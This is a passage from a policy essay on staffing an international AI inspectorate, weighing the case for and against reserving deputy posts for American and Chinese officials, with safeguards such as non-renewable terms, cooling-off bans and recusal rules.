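Letting the director choose the person is probably the most valuable limit, because the deputy then doesn't owe the job to a government. Guterres showed this is possible when he rejected Britain's nominees and appointed Griffiths. The UN's AI panel has a useful procedure, with an open call, published criteria and compulsory disclosure of conflicts of interest. Disclosure doesn't settle every dispute. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the panel because the Russian member has a senior job at a state-owned bank.

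A government can also put pressure on someone it did not choose. The United States might deny an American deputy a security clearance, which would make her less useful. A Chinese deputy could face detention or prison. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of Interpol, during a visit home, and a court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. The known charges did not concern Interpol's decisions, but any Chinese official considering a finding against China would remember the case. Meng had remained a vice-minister of public security while he led Interpol. An inspectorate should require its deputies to leave government before they take up their posts.

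A single non-renewable term gives officials one less reason to please governments, and it made European human-rights judges more independent. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, a director-general who wanted a second term would need both the American and Chinese governments to agree, and would know this while deciding cases about them. A single long term makes a poor appointment harder to correct, however, so the inspectorate would need a way to dismiss deputies for misconduct without the two governments controlling the process.

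The deputy will still need another job afterwards. A ban on returning to government for, say, three years would reduce the incentive to decide cases to please a ministry. It would also have to cover AI companies, because the company in Texas may have more to offer the American deputy than the State Department does. The inspectorate cannot stop anyone from hiring her, but it could hold back part of her pension until the three years are over. Such a ban would rule out ordinary secondment and discourage mid-career candidates. Candidates close to retirement would mind less, though many would have less recent experience of building AI systems.

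A rule that deputies stand aside from cases about their own country would remove the American deputy from the Texas case and leave the Chinese one, which Washington would find intolerable. If both deputies stood aside from American and Chinese cases, the findings would be well protected, but the posts would become little more than support posts.

Standing aside also conflicts with the main argument from credibility, that people learn something when an official agrees to a finding against her own country. She cannot endorse a finding she isn't allowed to read. The deputies can stand aside if the founders want the posts only to get the two governments to join. If the founders also want the deputies' agreement to make findings more believable, the deputies must take part, and the other limits on them have to be much stronger. Even strict rules for deputies would not be enough to protect independence,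 which also depends on votes on appointments and control of the budget.

### The case for reserving posts

An AI inspectorate would be pointless if either the United States or China stayed out. An inspectorate that could enter both countries would catch more violations than one that could enter neither, even if a deputy vetoed half its true findings. So if reserved posts persuade both governments to join, the posts are worth having even if they do a good deal of damage.

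The alternative to reserved posts may be the incident channel, where each government reports on itself, or a treaty like Scher and colleagues' draft, in which the two governments control every important decision, rather than a neutral inspectorate. An inspectorate with a director who has real authority and two deputies who can only dissent would be considerably more independent than either.

Reserved posts also make influence easier to see. Everyone would know which government an American deputy might favour, and colleagues could judge her objections with that in mind. It would be harder to spot the influence of an engineer whose loyalties they had never thought to question, and Washington got intelligence out of UNSCOM mainly through technicians and equipment.

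Two rival deputies can also watch each other. The Chinese deputy has good reason to notice if the American is delaying the Texas case, and the American has the same reason to watch her when the suspicious building is in China. This works best if neither can block a finding, because then they have much less to bargain with.

### The case against reserving posts

The seats on the UN panel did not win American support, and Washington has disregarded other organisations in which Americans held far more senior jobs. Washington would probably decide whether to join an AI inspectorate mostly on other grounds, such as whether it feared Chinese cheating more than inspections at home. If so, the founders would take on the risks of a reserved post for little benefit.

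A reserved post could make it harder for either country to join. The United States needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Opponents would only have to point out that a Chinese official would be reading evidence from American laboratories, and the companies would help them make that argument. China's security services would presumably object to an American deputy for the same reason. Each government might demand a post and then refuse to ratify the treaty because the other had one.

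The posts would also put other countries at a disadvantage, because they would depend on the inspectorate for warnings about the two states most able to build dangerous systems, and those two states would have the closest view of its work. If both preferred lenient inspections at home, their deputies might cooperate more than they competed. Other powers would ask for posts too, as Russia did when it proposed five deputies for UNSCOM.

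The two governments could protect most of their legitimate interests without a deputy. They could send observers to inspections of their own sites, take seats on a governing board and have their replies published with any finding. In the Texas case, Washington could use its reply to correct a mistake about the subsidiary, and no Chinese official would need to read the draft. A government's reply convinces fewer people than an endorsement from an official who was free to disagree. But if the American deputy dissented from every finding against an American company, her dissents would convince no more people than Washington's reply.
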